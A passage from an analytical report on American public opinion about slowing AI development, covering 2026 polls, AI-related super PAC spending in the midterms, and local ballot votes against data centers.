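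The panel also shows that people can quickly change their minds about something concrete. Between the two interviews, opposition to building data centers nearby rose by 12.5 points. The share saying the government had done too little to regulate AI rose by 3.4 points, which could be chance, and the share expecting AI to harm the country hardly changed. Annenberg didn't ask about the pace of AI or about a pause, so views on those could be more or less stable.

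### Does support survive counterarguments?

Support for limits on AI usually shrinks when people hear arguments against them, but it has seldom lost its lead. The largest drop was 16 points, in the America's New Majority Project poll about China. Support for speed rose by nearly as much, so most people who stopped supporting limits seem to have switched sides rather than become unsure.

A drop of that size would result if strong supporters stayed and about half of the lukewarm ones left. The published figures don't show whether that happened. The critics' reply in YouGov's 2023 experiment made almost no difference, but a short reply is much weaker than a campaign.

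Arguments can also push opinion the other way, as Hou and colleagues found with warnings of catastrophe. In these studies, people answered shortly after hearing the arguments. The effects might have faded by the following week, or grown if people had kept hearing the arguments from politicians they trusted.

A deliberative poll would be a harder test of this support. A random sample of citizens would read balanced briefings, question experts and discuss the issue in small groups before answering the original questions again. They would have time to think of drawbacks the pollster hadn't mentioned, such as lost jobs at a local data center, and to hear from people who disagree.

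### Are the parties moving apart?

Trump's rejection of an AI slowdown in September 2026 was a real-world test of public support for one. Zaller argues that people who notice political arguments tend to accept those from leaders on their own side and resist those from the other. The best-informed voters in both parties therefore move together when party leaders agree and diverge when they disagree. If he is right, Republican support for slowing AI should have fallen after September, most of all among Republicans who follow politics closely, while Democratic support held or rose.

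The table shows the share of each party that gave the cautious answer. Only rows with the same pollster and question wording can be compared to show a trend over time.

| Question | Date | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew: more concerned than excited | 2023 | 46% | 59% |
| Same question | June 2025 | 51% | 50% |
| Pew: little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly | 2024 | 59% | 60% |
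| Same question | Feb. 2026 | 65% | 53% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center: government has done too little to regulate AI | Feb.–March 2026 | 77% | 53% |
| Same question | June–July 2026 | 80% | 58% |
| YouGov, in Axios: AI moving too fast | May 9–11, 2026 | 77% | 68% |
| YouGov: AI advancing too quickly | May 29–June 1, 2026 | 71% | 66% |
| AP-NORC, in Labow: AI developing too fast | Sept. 24–28, 2026 | 76% | 54% |

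The parties' views had already shifted a lot before September. In 2023, concern was bipartisan in the sense that large shares of both parties were worried, but Republicans were clearly more worried. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) reports that this difference had disappeared by June 2025.

Between 2024 and 2026, the share with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans and rose from 54% to 74% among Democrats, according to Gottfried and colleagues. Trump replaced Biden during that period, which may explain some of the change, because people usually trust the government more when their own party runs it. But Republicans also became more trusting of AI companies and Democrats less so, although the election didn't change who ran those companies. These shifts offset each other,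 so the national share with little or no confidence in the companies was 59% in both years.

Republicans were 12 to 14 points less likely to say AI was moving "too fast" in September than in the two May polls. The gap is probably too large to be chance, and it fits Zaller's account. The change is easy to miss in the national totals, which were almost the same in the second YouGov poll and the AP-NORC poll.

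The before and after figures come from different pollsters, with different kinds of panels and slightly different wording. The best comparison is with YouGov's first May poll, because nearly everyone in it chose one of the three answers about pace, as in AP-NORC's poll. Democrats gave almost the same answers in the two polls, 77% and 76%. The difference between pollsters could explain the Republican drop only if it affected Republicans but hardly affected Democrats. That is possible, but a real drop seems somewhat more likely.

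It's unclear whether Trump's words in September caused it, because he had favored fast AI development well before then, and Democrats and Republicans already differed by more than 20 points on some questions. In March, 88% of Democrats and 59% of Republicans told the Quinnipiac University Poll that the government wasn't doing enough to regulate AI. 49% of Democrats were very concerned about AI, compared with 28% of Republicans.

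Republicans also haven't followed Trump on every AI issue. In October, 61% of them still wanted more regulation, according to Navigator Research. Gallup found that Republicans' trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 41% in 2025 to 35% in 2026, the largest drop in any political group. Between Annenberg's two surveys, Republican opposition to local data centers rose from 39% to 54%, even though Trump wanted AI built as fast as possible.

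Trump is also not a very credible messenger on AI, at least to the country as a whole. In September, 31% of adults approved of his handling of AI and 67% disapproved. Republicans surely rated him higher than that, but a president can sway only the party members who notice what he says about AI and trust him.

Caution toward AI doesn't seem inherently left-wing or right-wing. In Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, people on the left and right had similar preferences about how to regulate AI. That result combines seven countries, so it could miss a divide within the United States. But it suggests that any such divide would come more from party leaders than from voters' underlying values. A divide of that kind could grow quickly if Democratic leaders adopted a slowdown as their cause.

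### Which parts are firm?

Few people want faster or less regulated AI, and this is the firmest part of public opinion. Annenberg found in both winter and summer that 8% of adults thought the government had done too much to regulate AI. In the main 2026 polls, no more than 8% said AI was moving too slowly. Concern about AI is nearly as firm. It has lasted three years, and many people have started using chatbots in that time without becoming less worried.

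Support for a pause is less firm. Strong supporters might well stick with it through a hard campaign, but many lukewarm supporters could be persuaded to drop it. Republican support is most at risk, because the president opposes a slowdown and only a small majority of Republicans now say AI is moving too fast. The evidence is weakest on whether people would make sacrifices to slow AI. Most Americans say they would accept slower AI, but few expect to lose much by it, and hardly any have taken measurable action to bring it about.

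## Did AI decide votes for candidates in 2026?

AI probably decided very few contests between candidates in 2026. In one post-election poll, about 1% of voters said AI drove their vote, and a group that small could have changed the result only in extremely close races. Another figure that circulated after the election, 56%, is the share of voters who called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor. Many of them would presumably have voted the same way if AI had never come up.

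### The New York primary

The most expensive test was the June 23 Democratic primary for New York's 12th Congressional District in Manhattan. Alex Bores, a state assemblyman who had co-written New York's AI safety bill, the RAISE Act, lost to another state legislator, Micah Lasher. Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, reports that Lasher won with 39% of the vote. Bores came second, a few thousand votes behind.

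Most of the AI money came from super PACs, US political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates or coordinate with them. Super PACs that favor AI safety rules spent $19 million supporting Bores, while Leading the Future, which wants lighter regulation, spent $8 million against him.

The side with less AI money won, so the result is hard to call a victory for the industry. Lasher also had a $10 million contribution from former mayor Michael Bloomberg. Together with Leading the Future's $8 million, that put $18 million against Bores, nearly as much as the $19 million supporting him. Lasher had been expected to win anyway.

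Lasher and Bores had similar positions on AI. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on building data centers, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*. On election night he told the two AI companies behind the spending that he wouldn't take his cues from either of them, and he promised to pursue much the same AI rules as Bores. Because a Manhattan Democrat who wanted strict rules could expect them from either candidate, we can't tell from the result how many such voters there were.

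Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, told Axios that Bores was polling in the single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash to its attacks brought him close to winning. The timing is consistent with that explanation, but $19 million of supportive spending would also have made a little-known assemblyman better known. Without polls from the weeks between the first attacks and the first supportive ads, nobody can say how much each contributed.

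Results elsewhere that day were mixed. In Utah, Republican state lawmaker Doug Fiefia won a state Senate race after resisting White House pressure to drop an AI transparency bill. But in a US House primary in the same state, Karianne Lisonbee made a proposed data center a central issue and lost to the incumbent, Blake Moore, who had not opposed the project.

### Who paid, and how much

Two networks of super PACs accounted for most of the AI-related campaign spending in 2026, and each had one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans. Leading the Future started in August 2025 with about $100 million. It wants one set of national AI rules that would override state laws. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave it $25 million each, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife,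 Anna, gave another $25 million.

The other network, Public First, wants binding safety rules for frontier AI companies. Gage reports that Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First's nonprofit arm. Amodei, who called for a slowdown in September, had already given $1 million to the network's super PAC, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*. But safety rules are not the same as a slowdown, so a win for a Public First candidate isn't a vote for slower AI.

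In midsummer the safety groups were far behind in fundraising. But by November 6 they and their allies had spent $44.4 million on races for Congress, compared with $27.9 million for the pro-industry groups, according to a tracker that Gage cites. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that another tracker, run by the writer Molly White, put the combined total at $79 million across 68 seats, rather than $72.3 million.

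Leading the Future finished with just over $20 million in the bank, so the $27.9 million leaves much of its original $100 million unexplained. Some of the $100 million may have been pledges rather than cash. The network also moved more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of an investigation by The Intercept. A watchdog group alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules.

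### Why win rates mislead

Political groups like to announce what share of their candidates won, but they can raise that share by backing people who were going to win anyway. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC, achieved a high share this way. After the election, its spokesman told an industry newsletter that it had backed winners in 86 of 93 races, or about 92%.

*How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) separates those races by how close they were expected to be. Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races where they were clear or likely favorites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive races, little better than chance. About half of Fairshake's $154.5 million went to candidates who lost.

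The AI networks also backed mostly favorites. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mainly in safe seats, Stan reports. As of late October, only 5% of direct spending by AI super PACs had gone to contested general-election races. Adam Kovacevich, who founded a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that this kind of spending is partly a signal to other politicians about whom the industry will spend money to support or oppose. Spending in safe seats can send that signal, but the results there are weak evidence of what voters think.

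In races that weren't safe, the candidate's party mattered far more than which AI network was paying. The table covers 13 general-election bets that Gage names and excludes Leading the Future's safe seats.

| Network | Democrats it backed | Republicans it backed |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | 1 of 1 won | 0 of 3 won |
| Public First | 4 of 4 won | 1 of 5 won |

Party predicted 12 of the 13 results. Every Democrat won, and every Republican lost except Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska, whom Public First backed. In Florida's 25th District the two networks backed opposing candidates, and Leading the Future's Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, beat Public First's Republican, Scott Singer. If voters had been choosing on AI safety, that race should have been one of Public First's better chances.

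Two smaller groups tried to defeat candidates they linked to the AI industry: Tomorrow Together, a Democratic group, and Guardrails Alliance, which tech workers and teachers' unions fund. All 10 of those candidates lost, including Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, whom both groups targeted. Nine of the 10 were Republicans, in a year when their party lost more than 40 House seats to Democrats.

If each of those nine had an 85% chance of losing without any AI ads, there would be about a one-in-four chance that all nine would lose. That chance would be higher if the same national mood was hurting all of them. The 10th target, Representative Jimmy Gomez of Los Angeles, is a Democrat, so a national swing toward Democrats can't explain his loss.

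### Ads about other things

The AI super PACs Leading the Future and Public First spent more than $50 million in nearly 50 races, but their television and digital ads largely avoided the subject of AI, according to Curi (2026), in *Three questions that will define AI's political power*. Many voters who saw the ads would not have known of their connection to AI.

Leading the Future had a reason to avoid talking about AI, since most voters want more regulation of it, not less. Public First's silence on AI is better evidence that the issue doesn't change many votes. Public First had a popular position, plenty of money, and the ability to test its ads before running them, and it apparently concluded that other subjects would win more votes for its candidates. Its strategists had good reason to try to get this right, though they could have been wrong.

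Other groups did run ads about AI. Tomorrow Together spent $4 million attacking four House Republicans from Wisconsin, Arizona, Pennsylvania and Michigan for a vote in May 2025, when the House passed a budget bill that would have blocked state AI regulation for 10 years. *In the first "AI election," Democrats launch an ad blitz* (Curi, 2026) reports that the group had commissioned polls in the four districts. In each district, a majority said candidates' positions on AI mattered to their vote, and voters trusted Democrats more, by 7 to 10 points, to hold AI executives accountable.

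All four Republicans lost. However, the ads started only in the last week of October, when many people had presumably already decided or voted. "Matters to my vote" is also very easy to agree with.

Ads against data centers or technology companies were much more common. Democrats ran them in more than 130 races for Congress or governor, according to a Semafor report quoted in *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026). Their effect is harder to measure because there were few close races without them to use as a comparison, and because Democrats probably ran them in the races they were trying hardest to win.

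### The general election

On November 3, Democrats won both chambers of Congress. By the next morning they had taken at least seven Senate seats from Republicans, including one in Kansas, where Democrats had last won a Senate race in 1932 (Franzen, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*, 2026). They also won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia. All three states have many data centers, and the winners had taken a hard line against those centers (PBS News, *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead*, 2026).

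Leading the Future spent more on the Senate race in South Carolina than on any other general-election race. Two of its super PACs spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican, Darline Graham, Stan reports. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline".

The nickname was the kind of short, simple cue that Converse thought could reach nearly everyone, so this may be one of the races where the subject helped. But Democrats also won that night in Kansas and Texas, two other Republican states, and a national swing would explain all three results. The loss shows that $4.8 million of AI industry money wasn't enough to save a Republican in a conservative state in a bad year, but not that the money or the nickname cost her the seat.

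Ohio's Senate race has the same problem. Sherrod Brown called Husted the "face of data centers" and beat him. But the crypto industry had spent $64 million to keep Brown out of the Senate, White reports, and Elon Musk's super PAC helped Husted. Voters could have chosen Brown because they disliked data centers, crypto money, Musk, high prices, the war in Iran or several of these.

### How can 1% and 56% both be right?

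Polls of people who had voted gave very different impressions of how much AI mattered to them. In the AP Voter Poll of about 80,000 voters in all 50 states, about 4 in 10 said the economy was the most important issue facing the country and about 3 in 10 said the state of democracy (PBS News, *AP Voter Poll*, 2026). That leaves only about 3 in 10 for every other issue, including immigration, health care, the war and AI. With a sample that large, chance can't have shifted these figures much.

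The Republican polling firm Cygnal asked people what had driven their votes. A week after the election, its founder, Brent Buchanan, said, "AI was literally the bottom option at one percent." Mills (2026) reports in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* that when Cygnal asked the same voters which industries Democrats should crack down on, they put AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies.

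The 56% comes from an NBC exit poll. According to Gage, it is the share of voters who said AI and data centers were a "crucial or major factor" in their vote. It combines two answers, "crucial" and the weaker "major", and two subjects, AI and data centers. A voter who wanted to stop a nearby data center but had no opinion on AI itself could be part of the 56%.

Coverage soon dropped those details. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) reported that a majority of voters had called data centers a top issue, and a headline reposted in EPIC's *Tech Insider* (2026) shortened the finding to "56% Cite AI in Vote". Neither is exactly false, but "top issue" suggests that voters ranked AI above other issues, and voters can call something a major factor without ranking it.

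As in the polls before the election, far more people call AI important when they rate it separately than when they have to choose one issue. Other issues get high ratings too. In the AP poll, about half of voters said the cost of living was crucial to their choice, and about half said the same of government corruption, according to EconoTimes' *Four in 10 Voters Said Their Congressional Vote Was Meant to Oppose* (2026). Including the people who called these issues major factors would surely put both shares well above 56%.

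Denise, the invented voter from Ohio, chose a House candidate because of prices and didn't know that he opposed any slowdown of AI. If an exit pollster had asked her how much AI and data centers mattered to her vote, she might well have said they were a major factor, because the question would have reminded her of something she feels strongly about. She would then have been counted in the 56%, even though her candidate disagreed with her about AI.

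If the two polls had interviewed the same people, only about 1 in 56 of those who called AI a crucial or major factor would have named it as the main reason for their vote, but the real overlap is unknown. The 1% figure probably understates AI's full influence. Cygnal, like Gallup, would have counted some worries about AI as economic ones. AI may also have decided some voters' choice between two candidates they liked equally, even though it was only their third or fourth concern.

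### How close would a race have to be?

Suppose 1% of voters choose a candidate because of AI, and they would otherwise have split evenly between two candidates. If 80% of them choose the candidate who promises tougher rules, that candidate gets 0.8 points from the group and the opponent gets 0.2, so the lead moves by 0.6 points. In a state with 1 million voters, that is 6,000 votes.

Very few contests are that close. On the morning after the election, dozens of votes separated the candidates in Mississippi's Senate race, according to ABC News' *Voter Polls for 2026 US House Election* (2026). AI could have decided a race like that, but so could almost any other factor, including the weather. The table shows how many voters would have had to base their vote on AI, with the same 80 to 20 split, to account for the whole lead in four other Senate races that Democrats won.

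| Senate race | Democratic lead on November 4 | Share of voters needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ohio | 5 points | 8% |
| Maine, with 86% of votes counted | 8 points | 13% |
| Texas | 12 points | 20% |
| Georgia | 18 points | 30% |

In Ohio, a shift of 0.6 points would be about 27,000 votes, and Brown led by about 223,000. For the issue of AI to have decided the race, the share of voters who chose a candidate because of it would have to be about eight times Cygnal's national figure. That isn't impossible in a state where data centers were a big local issue, but showing it would take much better evidence than anyone has produced.

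In most elections a handful of House races also finish within 0.6 points, and AI may have decided one or two of those. Those seats wouldn't have changed who controls the House. According to *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026), Democrats were on course for as many as 261 seats, 43 more than they needed for a majority.

The New York primary was closer than most of these races, but a lead of a few thousand votes is still a lot to overcome with 0.6 points, which is only 600 votes for every 100,000 cast. AI may have mattered to far more than 1% of voters there, after months of ads and news coverage about it. But both candidates favored AI regulation, so those voters had no clear reason to split 80 to 20.

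The 80 to 20 split is a generous assumption. In a poll for the advocacy group Climate Power, battleground voters preferred Democrats on AI data centers by 21 points, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026). If voters who chose on AI split by about that much, or roughly 60 to 40, they would move the lead by only 0.2 points for each 1% of the electorate they make up. The shift would also be smaller if many of them already leaned toward the candidate they chose. If AI moved 1% of the electorate from a 65 to 35 split for the Democrat to an 80 to 20 split, the lead would grow by 0.3 points, half as much as if that group had started out evenly divided.

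The same arithmetic shows that AI can't have decided the votes of all 56%. If it had, even a 60 to 40 split among them would have given Democrats an 11-point lead from AI alone. In ABC's national poll, men split evenly and women favored Democrats by 58% to 40%, for a total lead of about 10 points. AI would then explain the entire Democratic victory, and prices, the war and Trump would explain none of it, although about 4 in 10 voters said their vote was meant to oppose Trump.

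### Was it an "AI earthquake"?

Axios called the election an "AI earthquake". Chow (2026) argues in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that anger over data centers helped Democrats win. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes their victories "at least partly" to voters' anxiety about AI and technology.

Hashim disagrees, writing that AI does not seem to have decided people's votes except in certain local races and ballot measures. Hashim had taken the same view in an article published before election day, and the results did little to contradict it. The Associated Press's *Republicans were punished in the midterms for Trump’s economic policies* (2026) gives rising prices as the main cause of the Republican defeat. According to Allen's *Polls underestimated the wave* (2026), Vice President Vance blamed the Iran war and also listed the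 cost of living, "America First" and relations with Israel. Vance did not list AI, but he had little reason to bring it up because his administration favors fast AI development.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because AI could have added to a general anger at the people in charge without being the reason many voters switched sides. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in Texas and Michigan, said at a Newsweek webinar on November 10 that voters felt the world was moving faster and slipping out of their control, and that they weren't angry about any one thing AI was doing. That feeling could easily lose the party in power some votes, but a pollster who asks voters to name the most important issue would miss it.

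The voter polls and the margins fit Hashim's reading better, but they are little help in estimating any small advantage AI gave Democrats. Nobody has shown that candidates who campaigned on AI gained more votes than similar candidates who didn't. That comparison would be difficult even with good data, because politicians of both parties moved in the same direction. Mamo noted that Governor Greg Abbott of Texas, a Republican who lost, and Governor Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania, a Democrat who won, both became more skeptical of data centers as the election approached.

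The results are better evidence on whether supporting limits on AI loses a candidate votes. A small group of committed opponents can make even a popular position risky, and Leading the Future tried to create a similar risk with money instead of voters. This failed in the close races. Manny Rutinel, who sponsored a pioneering state AI law in Colorado, won a House seat there, and Scott Wiener, who wrote California's best-known AI safety bills, won one in San Francisco. According to Stan, even Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working.

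Michigan's Senate race came closest to a vote on slowing AI. The Democrat, Abdul El-Sayed, wanted to ban superintelligence and create a federal agency to regulate AI, and he called AI the most important issue going into the election. He beat the Republican, Mike Rogers, whom a pro-AI group had supported with about $1 million. But El-Sayed also presented AI as an issue of jobs and living costs, and he attacked Rogers over Musk's support. Democrats also won almost all the close races that year. A candidate can therefore call for a ban on superintelligence and still win a large swing state, but the result doesn't show whether that position won him any votes.

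## Do local votes against data centers show support for slowing AI?

Local votes against data centers are only weak evidence that people want AI itself slowed. On November 3, 2026, the side that wanted to limit data centers won 40 of 41 local ballot contests. But opponents mostly cite concerns about water, electricity and life in their town, and only a minority mention AI. General unease about AI may still make them quicker to object.

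### What the measures did

Companies use data centers, which are buildings full of computers, to train and run AI and for many other purposes, such as storing files. The count of 40 out of 41 comes from Ballotpedia, a nonprofit that tracks elections. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) reports that voters approved 27 measures against data centers and defeated 13 that would have helped or endorsed them.

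| Type of measure | Contests | Where | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on all data centers | 5 | Ohio 3, California 1, Florida 1 | Approved |
| Ban on large data centers, or with narrow exceptions | 12 | Ohio 8, Kansas 3, Maine 1 | Approved |
| Six-month moratorium | 3 | Maine | Approved |
| Zoning rules, voter approval or financial guarantees | 5 | Ohio 4, Wisconsin 1 | Approved |
| Rezoning or other permission for data centers | 6 | Ohio 5, Nevada 1 | Defeated |
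| Advisory vote for or against data centers | 9 | Illinois 7, New Jersey 1, Ohio 1 | Against data centers |
| Extra review of large projects | 1 | North Dakota | Defeated |

More than half of the contests were in Ohio, and four of those concerned land for one project in Wilmington. The nine advisory votes changed no law. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *‘Like being hit between the eyes with a sledgehammer’* that Redbud Consulting, which counts 45 measures, found the same single exception.

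Few of the Ohio results were close. The Highland County Press' *Data centers go 0-for-21 in ballot initiatives around Ohio* reports that about 80% of Wilmington's voters rejected the rezoning. In the village of Perry, more than 87% voted to require data centers that receive tax breaks to guarantee the local tax revenue they promise. Kasler's *2026 vote will impact potential ballot issue to ban big data centers* (2026) reports that turnout in Ohio set a record, so the results reflect the views of more than a few activists.

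In July, leaders in Edgewater, Florida, considered letting voters decide on a permanent citywide ban on data centers (Baker, 2026, *Edgewater could let voters decide whether to ban data centers citywide*). The ban, the only Florida measure in Ballotpedia's count, went on the November ballot and passed. WFTV's *Edgewater residents to vote on potential AI data center bans this November* (2026) describes the choice as whether to permit AI data centers in the city's industrial zones, but Ballotpedia lists the measure as a full ban on data centers. The result doesn't distinguish residents who disliked AI from those who would dislike any huge server building.

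Voters in Piqua, Ohio, banned data centers by 2 to 1 and also recalled three city commissioners, including the mayor, for approving one for Meta a year earlier. In Trenton, Ohio, a ban blocked the city's plan to annex 600 acres for an Amazon project and left the future of another data center, already under construction, uncertain (Nissley (2026), in *Trenton votes to ban data centers*).

The exception on November 3 was Harwood, North Dakota, a town of about 940 people, where 325 of 430 voters rejected stricter reviews of large developments. A company was already building a data center there, and the reviews would have applied only to later projects, according to *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers* (Greenwood, 2026). The mayor, who opposed the measure, objected to calling it a simple referendum on data centers.

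Clarksville, Arkansas, became another exception on December 1, when voters let the local government issue up to $55 billion in bonds for a data center already under construction (Platt, 2026, *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town*). The two measures there concerned financing and were not a direct vote on building (McCauley, 2026, *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*). Opponents of data centers had won all six contests held earlier in the year, so their record by early December was 46 wins in 49.

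### Local opposition in national polls

Places that hold local votes on data centers aren't typical of the country. Opponents often have to collect signatures first, and they are unlikely to try where they expect to lose. In Joplin, Missouri, they submitted about 2,800 of the roughly 5,000 signatures they needed, according to Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*.

National polls don't have that problem, and they also show clear majorities against local construction. Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* found that in March 2026, 71% of adults opposed an AI data center in their area and about a quarter favored one. Overall, 48% of adults were strongly opposed, as were 56% of Democrats, 48% of independents and 39% of Republicans. By comparison, in Verasight's 2025 poll, 36% of adults strongly favored a temporary AI pause.

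YouGov found somewhat less opposition in its poll of May 29 to June 1, with 60% against local data center construction and 24% in favor. YouGov also asked about the pace of AI in that poll.

| Group | Oppose a local data center | Support one | Say AI is advancing too quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 64% | 22% | 71% |
| Independents | 63% | 18% | 59% |
| Republicans | 52% | 34% | 66% |

The share of adults who said data centers were mostly bad for the quality of life nearby rose from 30% in January to 49% in August, according to *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative* (Kennedy, 2026). The share who said they were mostly bad for home energy costs rose from 38% to 50%.

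The polls also explain why the results were so one-sided. In April, 55% of Ohioans opposed a data center near them and 27% were in favor, according to Pluribus News' *Data centers plunge in popularity as energy costs rise*. People who took a side opposed one by 2 to 1, the same ratio as in the Piqua vote. If most communities are close to that average, nearly all of them will vote against data centers, even though a third of the voters in each are in favor.

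### Winning alone on the ballot

Sherrod Brown, who had attacked his opponent over data centers, won Ohio's Senate race by 5 points. On the same day, Wilmington's voters rejected the data center rezoning by about 60 points. Wilmington isn't typical of Ohio, but much of the difference is because people weigh many issues when they choose a senator, while the rezoning vote was only about the data center.

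An issue affects the result of a Senate race only if people care enough about it to switch candidates. A ballot measure covers a single issue, so the votes of people who barely care about it count as much as the votes of those who care about it most.

If 670 of 1,000 voters oppose a data center and 330 want it, the opponents win a direct vote on it by 340. If 10 of the same 1,000 voters choose their senator based on the issue, and 8 of those 10 pick the candidate who is against data centers, that candidate's margin improves by 6 votes.

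If Denise, the invented voter, had also found a data center ban on her ballot, she could have voted for it and still chosen her House candidate because of prices.

A small group of people who care strongly about an issue can get it onto the ballot. In Wilmington, opponents needed only 1,122 valid signatures to force a vote on rezoning land for a $6 billion project. To win that vote, they needed most voters to agree with them, but those voters didn't have to care much about the issue.

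The recall in Piqua was closer to a single-issue vote than to a Senate race, because voters could remove a commissioner over the data center without having to accept a rival whose other views they disliked.

A proposal to slow AI might therefore do much better as a ballot question than as an issue in a Senate race. But the United States has no national referendums, and support for a ballot measure could shrink during the campaign.

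### Opponents' reasons

In April 2026, Gallup asked opponents of a local data center to say in their own words why they opposed it. People could give more than one reason.

| Reason | Share of opponents |
|---|---|
| Excessive use of resources | 50%, including 18% for water and 18% for energy |
| Quality of life, such as traffic or better uses for the land | About 20% |
| Economic harm, such as higher utility bills or the use of public money | About 20% |
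| Pollution, including noise | 16% |

Most of the remaining answers were concerns about AI itself. The practical concerns rank differently in other surveys. According to Fortune (2026), household costs ranked above the local environment in a survey of 6,872 registered voters by the consultancy Milltown Partners. In a November 2025 YouGov survey, worries about a community's quality of life were twice as important as electricity prices in explaining support, according to Axios' *Electricity rates aren't top concern about data centers, poll shows* (2026).

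AI looks more important when a pollster brings it up, both in surveys about data centers and in polls on voters' priorities. The University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026) describes a survey of 3,200 adults, 65% of whom opposed a local data center. When asked to rate five possible influences on their view, including AI development, close to 80% of opponents said that all five had mattered. But when opponents gave reasons in their own words, they most often mentioned water, resources and the environment.

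People don't always know or state their real reasons for opposing a data center. Opponents also have a practical motive to talk about water and noise, because a town council can act on those but can do very little about the risk of losing control of AI. Distrust of technology companies may also contribute to the opposition. Spotlight PA (2026) suggests that resentment of the executives behind the AI boom, such as Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, may be adding to the backlash in both conservative and liberal areas.

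### Are data centers unusually unpopular?

Many people object to any large project near their homes, so some opposition to data centers has nothing to do with AI. Gallup found that 71% of adults opposed a data center in their area, while 53% opposed a nuclear power plant. Opposition to nuclear plants has never exceeded 63% since Gallup began asking in 2001. Tom's Hardware reported that an Ipsos survey in late 2025 found 47% opposed to a nearby AI data center, a larger share than opposed new apartment buildings.

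The extra opposition could come from worry about AI, but it could also come from worry about electricity bills, since a nuclear plant produces electricity and a data center uses it.

Stephen Ansolabehere, a government professor, designed the November 2025 YouGov survey to compare a data center with a petrochemical plant, a car factory and an e-commerce warehouse. He concluded that people judge data centers "the way they judge other big industrial projects nearby" (Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices*). The public was divided on data centers at the time, and opposition has grown since, so the comparison might give a different result now.

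### A target for worry about AI, or a dispute about land?

Data centers may give people who are worried about AI in general something concrete to oppose. People in Ohio can vote on a local data center but not on how fast a company trains its next model. *The American People Really Hate Data Centers* argues that the opposition is mostly not about physical effects, because data centers now have much less support than coal plants, which measurably raise the death rate around them. Arguments about a data center's real costs and benefits also change few minds, according to the same post.

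Living near a data center doesn't explain much of the opposition to them. Pew found in April that people near an existing or planned data center had much the same views as everyone else, according to Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026).

Andy Masley, a researcher who reviewed several polls, argues instead that the backlash is about data centers and what people believe about them, not about AI safety, job losses or the power of big technology companies. This answers the comparison with coal plants, because people act on the harm they expect. Someone who believes a data center will drain the town's water has a good reason to oppose it, even if the belief is wrong, and may not trust a developer who denies it.

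The party figures in YouGov's poll also support Masley's view. More Republicans than independents say AI is advancing too quickly, yet Republicans are 11 points less opposed to data centers. The opposite would be expected if worry about the speed of AI were the main cause of opposition. Party loyalty could be hiding a link between the two, since Trump has strongly supported data centers.

In Annenberg's panel, opposition to nearby data centers rose sharply during 2026 without a matching rise in the share of respondents expecting AI to harm the country. So growing worry about AI probably didn't cause the increase. But people who were already worried may have turned against data centers once the buildings were in the news.

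Local events suggest that opposition to data centers is more about land use than about slowing AI. In June, voters in Monterey Park, California, approved a ban whose stated purpose was to protect air quality, drinking water and public health. Platt (2026) reports in *Mixed opinions, limited information about $6.6 billion data center* that opposition in Clarksville began only after developers started clearing trees.

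A local ban also does little to slow AI if the company can build in the next county, so a person who wants AI developed as fast as possible can still vote for the ban to keep the noise out of their town. In YouGov's poll, 60% opposed construction in their own community, but only 48% said new data centers were bad for the country, so at least a fifth of the opponents seem to see it as a local matter. The others may oppose data centers elsewhere too, but their reason could still be electricity or water use rather than AI.

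The evidence suggests that voters oppose local data centers mainly because of land-use concerns, with unease about AI adding to the opposition. If enough places refuse data centers, AI development could slow down whether or not voters intended it.

### How to tell the two readings apart

A split-sample experiment could describe the same data center to everyone, including its size, noise, and use of water and power, but tell one random group that it was for training AI and another that it was for streaming video. If 70% of the first group and 50% of the second opposed it, the AI purpose would account for 20 points of opposition. If the two figures were nearly equal, the AI purpose would explain little of the opposition.

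Existing polls allow only a rough version of this test. Gallup asked about data centers for AI, while YouGov defined them as facilities for storing and transmitting data. Among people with an opinion, about 73% were opposed in Gallup's poll and 71% in YouGov's, so mentioning AI seems to have made little difference. But YouGov's poll also included questions about AI, which could have led respondents to think of AI anyway.

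Pollsters could also ask opponents whether they would accept a data center that was silent, used no local water and paid for all its own power. Those who still refused would be the most likely to object to AI itself, and a follow-up question about a pause could check that. The University of Virginia asked a similar question about money. Half of the people who didn't support a local data center would have supported one for a one-time tax rebate of $10,000 or less, while 22% wanted more than $1 million. That suggests many objections are negotiable, though someone who fears AI could also take the money because they think one building makes no difference.

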